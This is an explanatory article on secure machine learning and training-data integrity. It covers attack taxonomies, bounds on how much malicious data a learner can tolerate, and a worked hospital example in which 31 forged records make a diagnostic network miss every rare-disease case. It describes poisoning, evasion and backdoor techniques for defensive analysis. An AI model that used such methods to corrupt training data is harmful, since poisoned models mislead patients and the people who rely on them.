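# Secure learning and the integrity of training data

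## What secure learning and data integrity mean

Secure learning is machine learning that performs well under stated adversarial conditions, where someone with an interest in its failure can influence the data. The subject lies between statistics and computer security, and it grew out of applications such as spam filters and network intrusion detectors, where hostile parties write part of the training data. Data integrity means that the training records are accurate, complete and free of unauthorised change. It does not guarantee secure learning, because of what a learning algorithm does with its records.

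### What the learner minimises

A supervised learner works from examples that already carry the right answer. In a spam filter's training set, each example is a message with a label, spam or legitimate. The learner has a family of candidate rules for turning a message into a label. Each candidate is a hypothesis, and a loss function puts a number on its mistakes: zero when the predicted label matches the recorded one, something positive when it doesn't. The learner keeps the hypothesis with the smallest total. For a training set $S$ of pairs $(x_i, y_i)$, a family $F$ of hypotheses and a loss function $\ell$, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, write this as

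$$f^* = \arg\min_{f \in F} \sum_{(x_i, y_i) \in S} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

If $F$ includes a lookup table that stores every training message, the table reduces the sum to zero but is useless on any new message. Designers therefore choose a simple family for $F$ or add a penalty for complexity to the sum.

Nobody needs labels for last month's mail, though. Write $P_T$ for the distribution that the training data come from and $P_E$ for the distribution of the data that the finished model will meet. The user cares about the expected loss on the second:

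$$R_E(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim P_E}\left[\ell(f(x), y)\right]$$

The learner can't compute the expected loss under $P_E$, because those data don't exist yet. It can only average the loss over the training set, which estimates the expected loss under $P_T$. Stationarity is the assumption that $P_T = P_E$. Under this assumption, the two expectations are equal for every hypothesis $f$, so a hypothesis from a simple family with low average loss on a large training set will probably have low loss on future data too. Without it, the training average may still be a good estimate of the expected loss under $P_T$, but that may differ from the expected loss under $P_E$.

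Suppose a spam filter is trained on 1,000 messages, of which 100 contain the word "watch", and 90 of those are spam. The filter is very crude. It must give every message with that word the same label, and it picks the label that makes fewer errors on the training set. Calling them all spam makes 10 errors and calling them all legitimate makes 90, so the filter calls them spam. If next month's mail resembles the original training mail, it will be wrong about one "watch" message in ten. Now suppose someone gets 81 more legitimate "watch" messages into the training set, about 7.5% of the enlarged total. Legitimate "watch" messages now outnumber spam ones 91 to 90, so the filter, still correctly minimising training errors, lets through every message with the word. It will now be wrong about nine "watch" messages in ten, even though next month's mail is the same as before.

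Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) point out in *The security of machine learning* that many real data sources are not stationary even without an attacker, and that an attacker with some control of either the training data or the later data can easily break the assumption of stationarity. They consider this the crux of secure learning. An attacker can choose the shift that does the most harm, whereas ordinary drift has no aim.

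### A definition that leaves a lot open

Work on this problem began before the term "secure learning" was in use. Statisticians developed formal methods for resisting bad records in the 1960s and 1970s, and by 1993 learning theorists were studying worst-case errors in training data. In 2006 Barreno and colleagues, at Berkeley, asked whether machine learning could be secure in the systems people were starting to deploy, using an intrusion detector as their running example. Security researchers often use "intrusion" and "attack" interchangeably, but Barreno and colleagues had to distinguish them, so they used "attack" for attempts against the learner that detects intrusions and "intrusion" for attempts against a computer system.

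Barreno's doctoral thesis, *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms* (2008), defines a secure learning algorithm as one that succeeds in adversarial conditions. Two years later, Barreno and colleagues replaced "succeeds" with "performs well", which means nearly the same thing but allows for degrees. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a paper that grew out of a 2010 talk, Huang, Joseph and colleagues use the title phrase for the study of machine-learning techniques that stay effective against an adversarial opponent. Secure learning is the goal of this wider field.

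By 2018 members of the Berkeley group were asking for good performance in a *realistic* adversarial setting. They conceded that judging whether performance is acceptable is highly subjective and depends on the adversary's assumed limits and the algorithm's task.

Both amendments seem right, but they make the definition harder to use. Without the word "realistic", no algorithm would qualify as secure, since an adversary who can write the entire training set can teach the learner almost anything. But somebody has to decide what is realistic. In 2010, Barreno and colleagues followed security researchers' usual habit of overestimating the attacker when in doubt. The concession about subjectivity is just as practical, because a filter that loses one legitimate message in 200 while under attack might suit a hobbyist's newsletter account but be intolerable for a hospital's referral inbox. A claim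 that an algorithm is secure is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the adversary and the task.

In 2018, researchers at the University of South Carolina applied the definition to Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a graph of variables joined by arrows, with a table of probabilities for each variable given the variables that point to it. Software can learn the arrows from records. The researchers reported finding no earlier work on how such learning holds up against an adversary. They kept the Berkeley wording nearly intact, but "well" has a different meaning for Bayesian networks. Barreno and colleagues had analyzed only classifiers with two labels, which fail by assigning the wrong label. A learned graph fails when an arrow is missing, unnecessary or reversed, and an analyst may draw a causal conclusion from that error without using the model to classify anything.

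In later work, Alsuwat, Alsuwat, Valtorta and Farkas, from the same group, turned this into a counting problem. They start with a database that one network generated and a second network that differs from the first by one missing, reversed or additional link. They then look for the smallest number of additions, deletions and substitutions in the database that will make the PC algorithm, a common method that builds the graph from statistical tests, return the second network. If that number is small, a few bad records can change what depends on what in the learned model.

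### Three uses of the word "integrity"

Alsuwat and colleagues call data integrity a "key component" in designing and using structure-learning algorithms such as PC. Papers in this field use the word "integrity" in several different senses.

Integrity can mean that a record is accurate. In computer security, it more often means that nobody has changed the record without authority. Suppose a patient who smoked for twenty years tells a nurse that she has never smoked. The nurse enters "non-smoker", and the hospital stores the record with a checksum, a short code computed from the contents that would almost certainly differ if the contents did. Five years later, a research team recomputes the checksum and gets a match. The record is unchanged but false. If the patient's cousin in the records office then changed the entry to "smoker" without authority, the record would become accurate but lose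 its integrity in the security sense.

One such entry hardly matters, but widespread denial does. In another invented example, half of 1,000 patients smoke, and lung cancer affects 10% of the smokers and 1% of the others. If 40% of the smokers deny smoking, and they have the same cancer rate as the other smokers, the records show 300 smokers with a cancer rate of 10% and 700 supposed non-smokers with a rate of about 3.6%. The tenfold difference in risk appears as less than threefold, even though there was no attacker and every checksum matches.

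Errors of this kind can also create relationships that don't exist. Liu, Constantinou and Guo (2020), in *Improving Bayesian Network Structure Learning in the Presence of Measurement Error*, observe that structure-learning algorithms often assume the data correctly reflect the variables' true distribution, and that measurement error can produce spurious links when they don't. Suppose smoking causes breathlessness only through bronchitis. Among patients with the same true bronchitis status, smokers are then no more likely to be breathless than non-smokers. But if doctors often misdiagnose bronchitis, patients with the same *recorded* status will include people with and without the disease, and the smokers among them are more likely to have it and so to be breathless. An algorithm given only the records will tend to draw a direct link from smoking to breathlessness. Liu and colleagues give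 such errors as one reason why tests on synthetic data often overstate how well these algorithms perform.

Proof that nobody tampered with the data therefore doesn't assure a model's user that the data is accurate. Data integrity in the full sense requires both accuracy and protection from unauthorised change, and each needs different evidence. A checksum can help show that a record hasn't changed, but only a comparison with the world, such as a blood test for nicotine in the smoking example, can show that it was right in the first place.

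The remaining use of "integrity" comes from the Berkeley taxonomy of attacks, in which Barreno and colleagues apply the word to a classifier's security goal rather than to records. That goal is to keep attackers from reaching the assets the classifier guards, and an integrity attack makes the classifier pass harmful inputs as harmless. A spammer who misspells a drug's name to get past a filter is mounting an integrity attack, even though the training records are unchanged. Someone who plants doctored messages in the training set so that the filter blocks ordinary mail has damaged the data, but in the taxonomy this is an attack on *availability*. A paper about training data may use "integrity attack" in either sense, so readers need to check which one is meant.

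### Poisoning and evasion

The spammer who misspells words and the attacker who plants doctored messages also differ in when they act. Poisoning means influencing a model by adding, changing or removing training records. The Berkeley papers call this a causative attack. In evasion, the attacker leaves training alone and crafts an input that the finished model misjudges, which is one form of what those papers call an exploratory attack. In the notation above, poisoning changes $P_T$ and evasion changes $P_E$. Both violate stationarity, but monitoring the training data might detect poisoning and cannot detect evasion.

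Checking training data for false records may not reveal poisoning, because an attack can use only accurate ones. In a scenario that Barreno and colleagues describe, a spammer plans a campaign around the line "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" Before launching it, he sends his targets harmless messages that contain "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that uses only which words occur, not their order, can't tell the two apart. The decoys are harmless, so they are correctly labeled legitimate. When the filter next retrains, it learns to associate these words with legitimate mail, and the campaign gets through.

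The trick works only if the filter retrains on the decoys before the campaign starts, and it works less well for a pitch full of words that strongly indicate spam, such as "Viagra". The spammer does his damage by choosing which true examples the filter sees. Each decoy is accurate, and nobody alters it after it arrives. The decoys count as an "unauthorised change" only if the term is stretched, since anyone is allowed to send an email.

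Data integrity does even less to prevent evasion. Suppose a filter correctly learns from accurate records that messages with the word "Viagra" are nearly always spam. If a spammer writes "V1@gra" instead, people can still read the message, but it no longer contains the cue the filter relied on. Cleaning the training set wouldn't help because the data had no errors. *Building trustworthy machine learning systems in adversarial environments*, a Virginia Tech dissertation, likewise distinguishes false data from malicious providers from carefully designed inputs, which can deceive even a well-trained model.

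In a system that keeps learning, a successful evasion attack can also poison the training data. If a disguised message reaches an inbox and the recipient never reports it, the filter may later train on it as legitimate mail. Barreno and colleagues noted in 2006 that continuous training lets a learner adapt to changing conditions but also lets an adversary influence how it changes, perhaps so gradually that the attack is hard to detect.

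Some guarantees about a model require data integrity, but integrity alone is not enough to establish any guarantee. The standard argument that low training loss leads to low future loss requires integrity, or something close to it, because the argument fails if an untrusted party wrote an unknown share of the training set. Methods designed to tolerate bad records rely on a weaker assumption, typically a limit on the share of bad records, but that assumption also has to be justified. Even when the records are sound, a claim about how a model will perform must also assume that the records represent the inputs the model will receive and that nobody will craft inputs to defeat it. Neither assumption follows from accurate records or an unbroken chain of custody.

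## Stating the security requirement for a learner

"Performs well in adversarial conditions" can't fail a test, because no result would contradict it. To make it testable, an analyst has to specify which attacks the learner must withstand and how much loss is acceptable under the worst of them. Write $S$ for the sound training records, $B$ for the records that an adversary adds, $\mathcal{B}$ for all the additions within his power, $H$ for the learning procedure and $b$ for the largest acceptable loss. $R_E$ is again the expected loss on future data. The requirement is then

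$$R_E(H(S \cup B)) \le b \quad \text{for every } B \in \mathcal{B}$$

One permitted attack that pushes the loss above $b$ refutes this claim, but no number of failed attacks can prove it, because an untried one may succeed.

In a hypothetical example, a hospital trains a diagnostic Bayesian network on 10,000 uncorrupted records, each containing a patient's findings and diagnosis. Partner clinics can also upload records, and an outsider who has gained access to one clinic's account can add up to 200. Before the hospital can test whether the network is still safe to use, it has to specify every term of the security requirement.

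### From the asset to the bound

Barreno and colleagues define a security goal as a requirement whose violation compromises an asset, so the hospital must decide what it is protecting before it can state a goal. Here the asset is the correct treatment of its patients. If the hospital were protecting the confidentiality of their records instead, it would need a different loss, and a network that never misdiagnosed anyone could still violate the goal.

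The hospital then has to decide what the adversary wants. Barreno and colleagues contrast a virus author, who wants a detector to pass his program as harmless, with an unscrupulous merchant, who wants the opposite error and hopes an intrusion detector will block traffic to a competitor's web store. They represent such motives by giving each side a cost function, which assigns a number to every possible label for every input. Suppose the hospital's outsider profits from treating a common condition that resembles a rare disease. He gains only when the network gives the common diagnosis to someone with the rare disease. A hospital that can't guess the motive can set a separate bound for each diagnosis.

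The adversary's knowledge is harder to specify. Huang and colleagues divide it into knowledge of the learning algorithm, of the features (the measurements that the algorithm uses) and of the data. They follow Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system's security should not rely on unrealistic expectations of secrecy. Designers should therefore assume that the adversary knows the algorithm. He can often guess the features too, and anyone who uploads records to the hospital has seen the form. Designers can more reasonably assume that he hasn't read the other patients' records, since hospitals usually protect those separately, although he could still learn a lot from published disease rates.

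The formula above covers every permitted addition, including the one a fully informed outsider would choose, so it needs no assumptions about what he knows. Such assumptions matter only if the hospital can't meet this requirement and settles for a weaker one, limited to the additions he could work out from what he knows. The weaker claim no longer holds once he learns what the hospital assumed was secret.

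Huang and colleagues describe two models of the adversary's control over records. In an insertion model, he writes a limited number of records and can put anything in them. In an alteration model, he can change any or all of the records, but only by a limited amount. For example, someone who sends extra traffic through a network can raise the volume readings for many time slots, but he can't remove other people's traffic or exceed the capacity of the links. The hospital faces insertion by an outsider, whose 200 records would make up just under 2% of the enlarged set of 10,200. This share is the contamination rate. The limit of 200 needs a basis in fact, such as an upload quota that the hospital's software enforces.

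The defender needs to decide separately whether to assume that the attacker controls the labels. According to Barreno and colleagues, a defender who carefully labels the training data by hand can sometimes safely assume that the attacker can't choose the labels. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) give a realistic case in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Attackers can submit files to the shared platforms that supply malware classifiers with training data, but antivirus signatures or other outside methods determine the labels. The answer can also depend on the setting. Huang and colleagues thought that people filtering their own mail were unlikely to mislabel it on purpose, but that many users of a web-based mail service might be malicious. In the hospital example, clinics enter the diagnoses themselves, so the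 outsider controls the labels too.

Overestimating the attacker has to stop short of assuming total control, since a learner could then learn little of use. Huang and colleagues also warn that assuming an adversary with unrealistic knowledge makes the analysis too pessimistic. If the hospital assumed that all 10,000 of its own records might be forged, it would have to reject every network, including those that could withstand any attack it will face. The hospital would do better to start from evidence and round up. If the quota is 150 and staff sometimes waive it, 200 is a sensible limit.

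The hospital still has to choose a loss and a bound. It could count every wrong diagnosis equally and bound the average, or it could count only the patients with the rare disease and bound the share that the network misses. Vassilev and colleagues don't recommend how much risk to accept, because they consider it highly specific to the application. One reasonable benchmark is how the hospital's doctors perform without the network. Suppose they misdiagnose 5% of all patients and miss the rare disease in 20% of those who have it. The hospital adopts these two figures as its bounds, because a network that does worse than this under attack is worse than no network. The bound on the average could not be arbitrarily low, since a limit that Kearns and Li proved in 1993 rules out a general guarantee of 2% or less against this much contamination.

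### Three axes for describing an attack

Barreno and colleagues classify attacks on learners along three axes, which they call influence, security violation and specificity.

Attacks on a learner can be classified by their influence: causative attacks, also called poisoning, interfere with training, while exploratory attacks leave it alone. According to Vassilev and colleagues, attackers sent millions of emails around 2016 to try to poison the classifier behind Gmail's spam filter, so that later malicious mail would get through. In an exploratory attack, a spammer might replace common spam words with rarer synonyms. The spammer may need a way to see which versions get through, and the rewording may cost sales.

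The security violation is the kind of harm an attack causes. In an integrity attack, something harmful gets past the filter, such as a fake invoice that reaches an accounts department. An availability attack interferes with normal use. Barreno and colleagues describe a spammer who puts a victim's address in the "From" line of a huge campaign. The victim's inbox fills with so many bounced messages, vacation replies and angry demands to stop that finding real mail takes too long to be practical. Huang and colleagues added privacy violations, in which the adversary uses the filter's responses to infer confidential information from its training data, such as whether a company's private mail had mentioned a merger.

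Specificity describes how narrow the attacker's goal is. A contractor who wants the filter to block a rival's bid for one job is mounting a targeted attack. An attack is indiscriminate if, for example, a spammer has hundreds of versions of the same advertisement and is satisfied when any of them gets through. Many attackers fall in between, and Barreno and colleagues treat this axis in particular as a spectrum.

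The axes are independent, so the original two-way splits give eight classes of attack. If the contractor poisons the filter to block the bid, his attack is causative, targeted and against availability. An attack's position on each axis also helps the defender choose a loss function. The harm from integrity attacks is concentrated on harmful inputs that pass as harmless, and the harm from targeted attacks on a few inputs. Average loss over all inputs is a reasonable measure of indiscriminate damage, but a targeted attack may barely change it.

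### The causative game

The order in which the two sides act also affects what a test can show. Barreno and colleagues set out a poisoning attack as a game:

1. The defender chooses a learning procedure $H$.
2. The attacker chooses a procedure $A_T$ for influencing the training data and a procedure $A_E$ for influencing the data that the finished model will meet.
3. $A_T$ determines the training distribution $P_T$. A training set $D$ comes from this distribution, and the defender trains the model $f = H(D)$.
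4. $A_E$, which may make use of $D$ and $f$, determines the later distribution $P_E$. An evaluation set $E$ comes from that.
5. Both sides incur costs according to how the model performs on $E$. The total is

$$\sum_{(x,y) \in E} C(x, f(x), y)$$

where $C$ gives the cost of labeling input $x$ as $f(x)$ when the true label is $y$.

The attacker moves after the defender and may know $H$, so a defence can't rely on surprising him. In the exploratory version of the game, he has no $A_T$ and can't control the training distribution. The hospital's outsider, by contrast, can't choose who falls ill, so he has no influence over $P_E$ and can only do damage through the training set.

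The hospital can measure different kinds of error on the same model and the same patients by changing the cost function. If every wrong diagnosis has a cost of 1, dividing the total by the number of patients in $E$ gives the average error. If only a missed case of the rare disease has a cost of 1, dividing the total by the number of patients in $E$ who have the disease gives the miss rate.

Barreno and colleagues also consider repeated play, in which each side can use what it learned in earlier rounds and tries to minimise its accumulated cost. Repetition can make a limit on the attacker ambiguous. If the hospital retrains every month and the outsider can add 200 records each time, he could have 2,400 in the training set after a year. The hospital therefore has to specify whether the limit of 200 applies to each training run or, as in this example, to the total.

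### Average error and one rare disease

The hospital can now write its requirement in two ways:

- *Average error.* Whichever records the outsider adds, up to 200, the trained network misdiagnoses at most 5% of later patients.
- *Rare disease.* Whichever records the outsider adds, up to 200, the trained network misses the disease in at most 20% of the later patients who have it.

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the hospital's staff have already drawn the network's arrows, which run from each finding to the diagnosis. Training then only fills in a table that lists, for each combination of findings, the share of matching records with each diagnosis. The network gives a new patient the most common diagnosis for their findings. Suppose also that later patients have the same mix of findings and diagnoses as the 10,000 sound records.

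The network trained on the sound records alone gets 250 of them wrong, or 2.5%. Fifty of the patients have the rare disease, and 45 of these show a distinctive pattern of findings. Only 15 other patients share the pattern, all with the common condition, so the network gives everyone with the pattern the rare diagnosis. It catches those 45 cases and misses the other 5, whose findings suggest something more common.

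This network meets the average-error requirement against every addition the outsider could make, and the proof is short. Picking the most common diagnosis for each combination of findings always minimises the number of errors on the training set. Let $f$ be the network trained on the sound records and $f'$ the one trained on the sound and added records together, and write $e_S$ and $e_B$ for the number of errors on the sound and added records. Then

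$$e_S(f') \le e_S(f') + e_B(f') \le e_S(f) + e_B(f) \le 250 + 200 = 450$$

The middle step holds because $f'$ makes the fewest possible errors on the combined set. The last step covers the worst case, where $f$ gets every added record wrong. So the outsider can't raise the average error above 4.5%, whatever he writes in his 200 records.

He can still make the network miss every case of the rare disease by adding 31 records with the distinctive pattern and the common diagnosis. Among records with the pattern, the common diagnosis then outnumbers the rare one 46 to 45, so the network gives every patient with the pattern the common diagnosis. Of these patients, it misdiagnoses the 45 with the rare disease and correctly diagnoses the 15 with the common condition, whom it previously got wrong. Total errors on the sound records rise from 250 to 280.

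| | No attack | 31 records added | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients misdiagnosed | 2.5% | 2.8% | 5% |
| Rare-disease cases missed | 10% | 100% | 20% |

The outsider has used less than a sixth of his allowance, and his records make up about 0.3% of the training set. An ordinary accuracy test would probably not reveal the attack. On 1,000 new patients, the hospital should expect 25 errors from the sound network and 28 from the poisoned one, and chance alone often produces a bigger difference. Only about five of those patients would have the rare disease. To test the rare-disease requirement, the hospital would have to collect cases of the disease on purpose, from a source that the outsider can't reach.

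The result depends on what the outsider can control. If he could add only 29 records, the rare disease would keep its majority, 45 to 44, and the same network would meet both requirements. If he could add 200 but the hospital confirmed every diagnosis itself, he would need 31 genuine patients with the pattern and the common condition. Such patients occur at a rate of 15 per 10,000, so he would have to search the files of about 20,700 patients. That is much harder than inventing records, but a large chain of clinics could do it, and every record it sent would be accurate.

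### The same choices in the NIST taxonomy

NIST published the current edition of its taxonomy in March 2025. In it, Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks on predictive models by the stage of learning and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. These headings largely overlap with the Berkeley work, but some categories are broader and one familiar word has a different meaning.

Their list of attacker capabilities includes writing training records, controlling the model's parameters, the source code of the learning algorithm or the inputs to the finished model, and sending the model queries. They list limits on the attacker's control over labels separately. The hospital's requirement covers only added records. Someone could ruin the network by editing the training script without touching a record, so the hospital would need a further requirement for that.

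Vassilev and colleagues classify attackers by how much they know about the system. White-box attackers know everything, black-box attackers know little or nothing, and gray-box attackers fall in between. The white-box assumption is very strong and is used mainly to test a system against the worst case. The hospital's proof for average error holds even against a white-box attacker, because it covers every possible set of 200 records.

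In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants a pattern in some training records, then puts the same pattern into a later input to trigger the error he wants. Vassilev and colleagues describe backdoor attacks as the only ones in the literature that need control of both training and testing data. The causative game already allows for such attacks, since the attacker chooses both $A_T$ and $A_E$.

The NIST taxonomy defines "integrity" differently. An integrity violation makes a model perform against its intended objectives and produce the predictions the adversary wants, whether or not a harmful input passes as harmless. The contractor who poisons a filter to block a rival's bid is attacking availability in the Berkeley sense, but NIST's definition would make this an integrity violation. NIST's definition also fits the hospital better, because misdiagnosing a patient is not the same as letting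 a harmful input pass as harmless.

The hospital outsider's attack more closely matches what NIST calls subpopulation poisoning, which affects every input in a group that shares certain features, like the patients with the distinctive pattern. It needs only a small number of poisoned records, proportional to the size of the group. Vassilev and colleagues report that poisoning aimed at availability usually shows up in standard measures such as accuracy, because it degrades the whole model. They call targeted poisoning "notoriously challenging to defend against" and cite an impossibility result for subpopulation poisoning. This is good reason to write a separate requirement for any small group whose misdiagnosis would be serious, even if the learner provably meets the average-error requirement.

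NIST intends to keep revising the taxonomy, and its terms can change between editions. In SC Media's *NIST releases new AI attack taxonomy with expanded GenAI section*, Vassilev said that the 2025 edition had renamed the "abuse" class of attacks on generative models "misuse" and widened it to cover more kinds of exploit. A hospital that uses NIST's terms in its requirement should therefore cite the edition.

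## How much corrupted data a learner can withstand

The hospital set its bound on average error at 5%. No learning algorithm that gives one fixed diagnosis for each combination of findings could have offered a general guarantee of an error below 2% against the same outsider.

The proof comes from probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, a theory Leslie Valiant founded in 1984. A PAC learner must, with high probability, produce a hypothesis whose error is below a chosen level $\varepsilon$, whichever rule in a known class is the true one and whatever distribution the examples come from. Servedio (2025) explains in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* that the learner can only "probably" succeed because any sample may be unlucky, and only "approximately" because ruling out every rare case could require seeing every possible input.

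### Two truths behind the same records

In 1985 Valiant added an adversary who, each time the learner asks for an example, supplies it with fixed probability $\beta$ and can put anything in it. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, assumed that the adversary has unlimited computing power and knows the true rule, the distribution and the learner's internal state. They proved that no learner whose hypothesis gives each input a fixed label can guarantee an error below $\varepsilon$ once $\beta$ reaches $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$. At 90% accuracy, the limit is about 9.1% contamination.

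Kearns and Li gave the learner separate sources of positive and negative examples. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, proves the same limit for a single source, and the idea is short. Take two hypotheses, $f$ and $g$, that disagree only on a region of probability $\varepsilon$. If $f$ is true, sound examples from the region arrive at rate $(1-\beta)\varepsilon$ and carry $f$'s label. The adversary puts all his examples in the same region with $g$'s label, so these arrive at rate $\beta$. If $g$ is true, he does the reverse. The learner can't tell the two cases apart when the rates are equal:

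$$\beta = (1-\beta)\,\varepsilon, \quad\text{so}\quad \beta = \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}$$

Half the labels in the region then agree with $f$ and half with $g$, whichever is true, so more data won't help the learner decide between them. An adversary with a higher $\beta$ can produce the same even split by sometimes supplying honest examples. If the region is a single input, the hypothesis must match either $f$ or $g$ there, and its error will be $\varepsilon$ if it matches the wrong one.

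Solving for the error gives $\varepsilon = \beta/(1-\beta)$. The hospital's outsider writes 200 of 10,200 records, so the limit is 200/10,000, or 2%. Suppose 200 of the hospital's own patients share one pattern of findings and all have diagnosis A. The outsider adds 200 records with the same pattern and diagnosis B. If the real patients all had B instead, he would add 200 records with A, and the file would be exactly the same. A network that gives everyone with the pattern a single diagnosis misdiagnoses 2% of patients in one of the two cases.

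The hospital can also reach this limit. Its proof for average error showed that the trained network makes at most 200 more errors on the sound records than the best network does. If some network fits the sound records perfectly, the trained network makes at most 200 errors in 10,000, so simply minimising training errors does as well as any method that commits to one answer per pattern.

Getting close to the limit takes a lot of data, however. According to *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound*, a learner needs on the order of $\varepsilon/\Delta^2 + d/\Delta$ examples, where $\Delta$ is the gap between $\beta$ and $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, and $d$ is the VC dimension of the class, the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible way. Cutting the gap to a tenth multiplies the first term by 100.

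Kearns and Li's limit holds for hypotheses that give each input a fixed label, whatever the sample size, the computing time or the family the hypotheses come from. It requires a class containing two rules that agree on some inputs and disagree on others, as nearly every useful class does, and a distribution that gives the disputed inputs enough weight. If a hospital knew from medical evidence that every pattern of findings with a disputed diagnosis covered less than 2% of its patients, the worst case would not arise in that form, and a better guarantee might be possible. The limit also does not predict the error of any particular network. The hospital's network misdiagnosed 2.5% of patients before anyone attacked it, because some patients with the same findings have different diseases.

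### Why accidents do less harm

Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, studied a milder kind of error and found that a learner can tolerate it at any rate below one half. In their model, the examples come from the right distribution, but random noise reverses each label independently with a fixed probability. They give the example of a customs official learning to recognise smugglers, who sometimes misses a smuggler's stash or blames an ordinary traveller for contraband that someone else hid in the luggage.

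Write $\eta$ for the chance of a reversed label, and take a hypothesis with true error $d$. It disagrees with a recorded label if it is wrong and the label is intact, or if it is right and the label is reversed. The probability of a disagreement is therefore

$$d(1-\eta) + (1-d)\,\eta = \eta + d\,(1-2\eta)$$

On average, the true rule disagrees with a share $\eta$ of the records, and any hypothesis with an error of $\varepsilon$ or more disagrees with a share at least $\varepsilon(1-2\eta)$ larger. This gap narrows as $\eta$ approaches one half, but until then the true rule still has the fewest expected disagreements, so a learner with enough records can eliminate the bad hypotheses by counting disagreements. In Angluin and Laird's argument, the number of records the learner needs grows with the inverse square of the gap. Raising $\eta$ from 20% to 40% cuts the gap to a third, so the learner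 needs nine times as many records.

Suppose the hospital's clerks confuse diagnoses A and B at random in 20% of 10,000 records. That makes 2,000 false records, ten times as many as the outsider can write. But among the 200 patients with the disputed pattern, only about 40 have the wrong diagnosis, so the majority is still correct. More than 100 of the 200 records would have to be wrong to change that, which is over ten standard deviations above the expected 40. The outsider can force a tie with only 200 records because he gives all of them the disputed pattern.

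Diochnos's survey suggests that the harm an adversary can do depends on whether he can concentrate his errors, not on malice alone. In one model it includes, coin tosses still pick the records, but an adversary decides what label each of them gets. Diochnos shows that minimising training errors needs no more data here than under purely random reversals. At a rate of 20%, this adversary can still change only about 40 of the 200 disputed diagnoses. Kearns and Li's adversary also has to wait for a coin toss, but he can then replace the whole record, so he can turn a patient with a broken ankle into one with the disputed pattern. Diochnos reserves the word "poisoning" for attackers who have a fixed budget and choose which records to change.

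Accidental errors can be concentrated too, and then Angluin and Laird's result doesn't apply. It assumes that every label is equally likely to be reversed and that the rest of the record is correct. Smokers who deny the habit break both assumptions, because the false entry is a finding rather than a diagnosis and all the lies go in the same direction. A clinic that always misreads the same kind of scan puts all its errors into one group of patients, much as an attacker would. The result also assumes that the learner can find the hypothesis that disagrees with the fewest labels. Angluin and Laird showed that this search is intractable in general, although they gave a fast method for one important class of logical formulas.

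### Recent changes to the limit

Kearns and Li remarked that their results also hold for hypotheses that toss coins. For this limit, that turns out to be wrong. If a hypothesis gives each patient with the disputed pattern diagnosis A or B at random, it is wrong about only half of them, whichever diagnosis is true. The hospital's limit then falls from 2% to 1%. Researchers proved in 1999 that no learner can do better than half the old limit, but their own method reached it only with samples larger than the number of possible inputs. With samples of a more practical size, they could reduce the old limit only to six-sevenths. Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, closes this gap with an algorithm that comes as close as desired to

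$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{\beta}{1-\beta}$$

and needs a number of examples proportional to the VC dimension.

A randomised hypothesis is equivalent to one that reports probabilities, so a doctor could use it without diagnosing patients by coin toss. A network that gives even odds for A and B may be more useful than one that names the wrong disease, because the doctor would know to order another test. Blanc also shows that a learner can get nearly the same improvement with fixed answers, provided that no single input makes up much of the data. The learner picks each disputed input's answer at random once, in advance, and keeps it, so about half of these inputs get the right answer. This wouldn't help the hospital if all the disputed patients had identical findings, because they would share one entry in its table and all get the same answer.

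An adversary who can alter existing records is more dangerous than one who adds the same number. In a model called nasty noise, the adversary sees the whole uncorrupted data set and then chooses which records to corrupt. If 400 of the hospital's 10,000 patients share a pattern, the adversary can change 200 of their diagnoses and create a tie in the diagnoses for 4% of patients. The table applies Blanc's formulas to the hospital. Each figure is the lowest average error any learner can guarantee in the worst case, ignoring a small excess that shrinks with more data.

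| What the adversary can do | Fixed answers | Probabilities allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Add 200 records to 10,000 | 2% | 1% |
| Alter 200 of 10,000 records in any way | 4% | 3% |
| Change only the diagnoses in 200 of 10,000 records | 4% | 2% |

The 3% falls to 2% if the learner knows how common each combination of findings is. The learner can estimate this from a large enough sample of patients whose findings are trustworthy, even without their diagnoses. A hospital that can't afford to check thousands of diagnoses might still collect such a sample. But the hospital also needs to know which adversary it faces, because Blanc proved that no single algorithm can achieve both the 1% in the first row and the 2% in the last.

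These figures don't account for computation time. In *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked whether an adversary who chooses which records to corrupt also makes learning harder for algorithms that must finish in a reasonable time. They found that he doesn't if the algorithms must work on every distribution, in the sense that anyone can convert an efficient learner for Valiant's adversary into an efficient learner for the nasty one at the same rate of corruption. According to Blanc's later paper, the conversion raises an error of $\tau$ to about $\tau(1-\beta)+\beta$, which accounts for the two-percentage-point increase from the first row of the table to the second.

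The answer is very different for algorithms designed for one known distribution. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, Blanc and colleagues constructed learning problems that an efficient algorithm can solve to high accuracy when the corrupted records are picked at random. If an adversary picks a thousandth as many records to corrupt, no efficient algorithm can reach even 51% accuracy. Their construction can make this ratio arbitrarily large. They built the problems from cryptographic functions, so there is no reason to expect such a gap in an ordinary diagnostic model. Still, anyone who tests a learner by corrupting random records should not assume that it will tolerate the same number of corrupted records when an adversary chooses them.

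### Errors aimed at a few inputs

All these limits apply to the average error over all inputs, which can be low even when errors are common in a small group. The argument about two indistinguishable truths also shows that, to force a tie over such a group of patients, the adversary needs about as many false records as the group has records, minus any that already favour his answer. This is why 31 false records were enough to hide the hospital's rare disease.

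*Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (2022) describes learners that can certify some individual predictions as correct, provided the adversary has corrupted no more than a stated amount of the training data. The guarantee holds even if the adversary knew the input in advance.

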